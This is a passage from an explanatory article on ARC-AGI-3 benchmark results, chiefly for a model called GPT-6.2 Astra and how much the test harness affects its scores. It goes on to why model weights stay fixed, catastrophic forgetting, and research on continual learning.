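| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

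Both setups used the same weights, so the gap in scores shows how much worse Astra does when it has to rebuild its reasoning from notes. Preserving the reasoning also made every run cheaper. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because without any, it did more of its thinking in visible text, which it could keep.

The harness doesn't account for all of Astra's lead over earlier models. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats as the fair comparison. Even with its reasoning preserved, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

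Higher scores achieved with other harnesses can be weaker evidence of learning. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If a harness like that contains hints about the games, its designers have done some of the learning. Chollet rules out harnesses that are custom-made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as the company reports them and the cost. Astra's harness meets these criteria.

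Astra uses actions efficiently but is expensive to run. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 hidden games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. It also estimates that a player's brain uses 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game, but this is a poor comparison with Astra's price, which also covers chips, buildings and staff.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

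When ARC Prize launched the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. It wants its next tests to cover open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". By Chollet's criterion, AGI arrives only when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. In November, Google's *Humanity's First Exam* still contained a few questions that were easy for people but hard for GPT-6.2 Astra.

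In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovations "remain firmly within the realm of science fiction". But after Astra's release, he said that progress had been twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

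### Did training prepare the models for the test?

A sceptic can reply that developers did the learning, by training their models on large numbers of similar puzzles or games. A Fast Company article, reposted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, quotes a description of this approach to ARC-AGI-2 as "preemptive brute forcing". Chollet told the magazine he expected developers to do the same with ARC-AGI-3, though it would be harder and more expensive.

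The scores of other models give the sceptic some support. If the puzzles and the games measured one general ability to learn, models that did well on the first should do well on the second. Many don't:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (September) | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 81.7% | 2.6% |
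| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | 61.4% | 10.1% |

Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, nearly matches Sonnet 5.5 on the puzzles, but its score on the games is less than 1/28 as high. One possible reason is practice on puzzles in this format, which has been public since 2019. Another is that the games require exploration and a good record of what has happened, while the puzzles don't. The standard harness may also account for some of the low scores, as it did for GPT-5.6. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness.

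The timing is stronger evidence for the sceptic. Both times ARC Prize changed its test, leading models' scores fell to a few per cent or less, then recovered with newer models. The improvement at the games came from OpenAI training new models, not from GPT-5.5 getting better as it played. Astra scored 96.7% with private reasoning switched off, which also suggests that training had given it good habits for exploring a game, since it could play well without most of its deliberation.

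Even with good habits, however, Astra still had to work out the controls and goal of each hidden game, because the hidden games differ from the public ones. People who have played many video games also learn new ones quickly, and we still call that learning. Under Chollet's formula, such preparation counts as prior knowledge and lowers the score, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of it Astra had. The next test with a new format will reveal more about Astra than further games of the same kind, provided that ARC Prize runs it on the existing model before anyone can train for it.

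Case and Danger argue in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the ARC-AGI series was meant to detect only a bare minimum of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Their own program, which has no neural network, searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It beats o3 on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, solving 13% of them at a cost of $0.000035 each, but nobody would call it AGI.

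### Learning from the prompt

Astra learned the games through in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its input while its weights stay the same. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, drew attention to this ability by showing that GPT-3 did many tasks better after reading a few worked examples.

Models can learn from a prompt because the calculation for each new token draws on the tokens before it. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described parts of networks they called induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier appearance of the current token and makes whatever followed it more probable. If a letter has mentioned "Dr Okonkwo" and the text later reaches "Dr", the head makes "Okonkwo" more probable. It can do this even though the weights contain nothing about this doctor, because the procedure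 they store works for any name.

Models can learn a lot in context. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2023) devised a test in which a model must translate Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, using a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that, for the models they tested, almost all the benefit came from the book's example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. A model that learns this way may imitate the examples well but be unable to apply a rule they don't illustrate.

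A conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so without the book, it will answer questions about Kalamang no better the next day than it did at the start. ARC Prize says its games test "continual learning" because players carry lessons from one level to the next, but the term usually means learning that lasts after a task is over. The notes in ARC Prize's standard harness last only as long as the game.

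### Why the weights stay fixed

Developers could update a model's weights after every conversation, but they have several reasons not to. Millions of people use the same weights, so one customer's secrets could turn up in another's answers. Users could also teach the model to behave badly. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch, after people on Twitter got it to produce racist messages. The results of a company's safety tests also may not hold after an update, because the company ran them on the earlier weights.

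Giving each customer a separate copy would avoid the first problem, but a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Low-rank adaptation needs less storage because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, the correction can be the product of two thin tables, one 10,000 by 8 and one 8 by 10,000. That is 160,000 numbers to store instead of 100 million. Companies already use such corrections to specialise models, but training one requires suitable examples and a way to check the result, which an ordinary conversation doesn't provide.

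### Saved notes

In most products that seem to remember their users, the harness saves useful facts as text notes, searches them when a new conversation begins and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. This search, called retrieval, works well for a client's address, a preference for short emails or the steps of an office procedure. Users can read and correct what the system has stored.

Even within a single task, developers have to decide what the model keeps. ARC Prize (2026) describes two of the prize-winning entries in its contest for small open models. The winner discarded its oldest messages and kept only its instructions and recent history. The runner-up also kept a running summary, which it updated about every ten moves. A note helps only if the model wrote it and the search finds it at the right time. Astra chose its own notes in the standard harness and still scored more than 35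 points lower than when it kept its reasoning, which suggests how much notes can leave out.

Skills are harder to write down than facts. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison, an American, could no longer form new memories of events. He practised tracing a star while seeing it only in a mirror, and he improved over three days, although each day he believed he had never done it before. By contrast, a model with saved notes can look up that it did a task yesterday and how it went, but its network has not changed with practice.

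This matters less for a model than for a person, because a model can read thousands of words of advice in seconds before every job. Greg Brockman has a point when he calls it a detail whether a model stores lessons in notes or in its weights, as long as the notes produce the same improvement. Notes are least likely to do that after months of work, when the lessons no longer fit in the prompt and many are hard to put into words. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for memory storage, which reflects this limit.

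### Why new learning erases old skills

A network that trains on a new task often gets worse at earlier ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to other numbers, then lost that ability as it learned to add two.

A network with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose its output is

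*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

Task A has the inputs (1, 1) and the right answer 10. The weights (5, 5) solve it. Task B has the inputs (1, 0) and the right answer 2. Training on B alone lowers *w*₁ from 5 to 2 and leaves *w*₂ at 5, because *w*₂ has no effect on the network's answer to B. The network now gets B right but answers 7 on A. The weights (2, 8) would solve both tasks, but training on B alone doesn't move *w*₂ towards 8.

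The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. Training on A and B together does find (2, 8). In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain does something similar, with the hippocampus storing new experiences quickly and replaying them, partly during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb them gradually. For a large model, replay can mean retraining on a great deal of old material, which a company that builds on someone else's model may not have.

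Another method, elastic weight consolidation, does without the old examples. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed it in 2017. It adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old task:

Total loss = loss on B + (*λ*/2) × Σ *Fᵢ* (*wᵢ* − *wᵢ*\*)²

Here *wᵢ*\* is the value of a weight after task A, *Fᵢ* estimates how much that weight mattered to A, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, *F* is the same for both weights. If the loss on B is (*w*₁ − 2)² and the penalty is equally strong, training settles at *w*₁ = 3.5, halfway between 2 and 5, while *w*₂ stays at 5. The network then outputs 8.5 on A and 3.5 on B, both wrong. The method works better in large networks, where different tasks can rely on different weights, but it still protects old skills by making new ones harder to learn.

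### Attempts at lasting learning

Some systems already learn by changing their weights during a test. The top entries in the 2024 and 2025 ARC contests used test-time training, which adjusts a network on the examples in each new puzzle before it answers. Chollet and colleagues describe this as turning the weights into a program for solving that one puzzle. This method suits the contest because every puzzle has a different rule, so there is little reason to keep the changes. In a job, however, an employee has to remember how to use the booking system from one day to the next, no matter how quickly she can learn it.

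*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, which Idan Shenfeld and colleagues published in January, reports one of the more promising results of 2026 on lasting learning. Their method turns in-context learning into changes in the weights. The same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes a worked example, while the student gets only the question and writes an answer. Training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's, so the model in effect learns to answer as if it had the example.

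This method causes less forgetting than ordinary training on worked examples, in which a model learns to imitate text it might never have written. Shenfeld had found earlier that models forget more when training changes their answers more. In this method, the student practises on its own answers and the teacher is the same model, so the changes can be small. In the experiments, one model learned several skills in succession without losing the earlier ones.

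That is real continual learning, but it is far from what an employee does. The models were much smaller than Astra, and the researchers chose the skills and supplied the examples. The method depends on in-context learning, so it cannot teach a model anything the model fails to grasp from an example. It also does not determine which of a day's experiences are worth keeping, or which were mistakes, such as Opus 4.7's theory about teleportation.

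### How much language a child hears

People also learn from far fewer words than language models do. The researchers who run the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on little data, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, about 100,000 times as many.

The raw ratio overstates the difference in learning efficiency, because Llama 3 also learned about tax law, organic chemistry and dozens of programming languages, none of which most 13-year-olds know. The BabyLM contest has shown that networks can learn much of English grammar from 100 million words or fewer, although they pick up little of the knowledge that makes larger models useful. The ratio may still show that language models learn very inefficiently. Bach makes this kind of objection to current AI,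 and Chollet's definition gives a system less credit for skills that took more experience to learn.

Children also learn from more than words. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, assuming 16,000 waking hours at two million bytes a second. Llama 3's training text comes to about 6 × 10¹³ bytes, so by this count the child has had more data. Much of this visual data is repetitive, however, and blind children learn to speak and reason without it. The comparison shows that word counts omit some of the data children learn from, but it doesn't show that sight is the reason they need fewer words than a model.

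The other reading compares pre-training with evolution instead of childhood. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, but people don't count those years as part of the time a child takes to learn a word. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has called pre-training a crude version of evolution. If this comparison is right, learning should be measured from the end of pre-training, as ARC-AGI-3 does by counting actions from the first move of a game.

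The comparison with evolution works for general abilities but not for facts. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. It can pass on a good way of learning and some expectations about objects and people, but not the rules of chess or the history of France. A trillion-weight model has room for more than 2,000 times as much, and its weights hold facts, habits and ways of learning together. Chollet and colleagues say AGI still needs new ideas, including a method for separating knowledge from reasoning. A tester could then remove what a model already knows about mazes and see how quickly it learns a maze.
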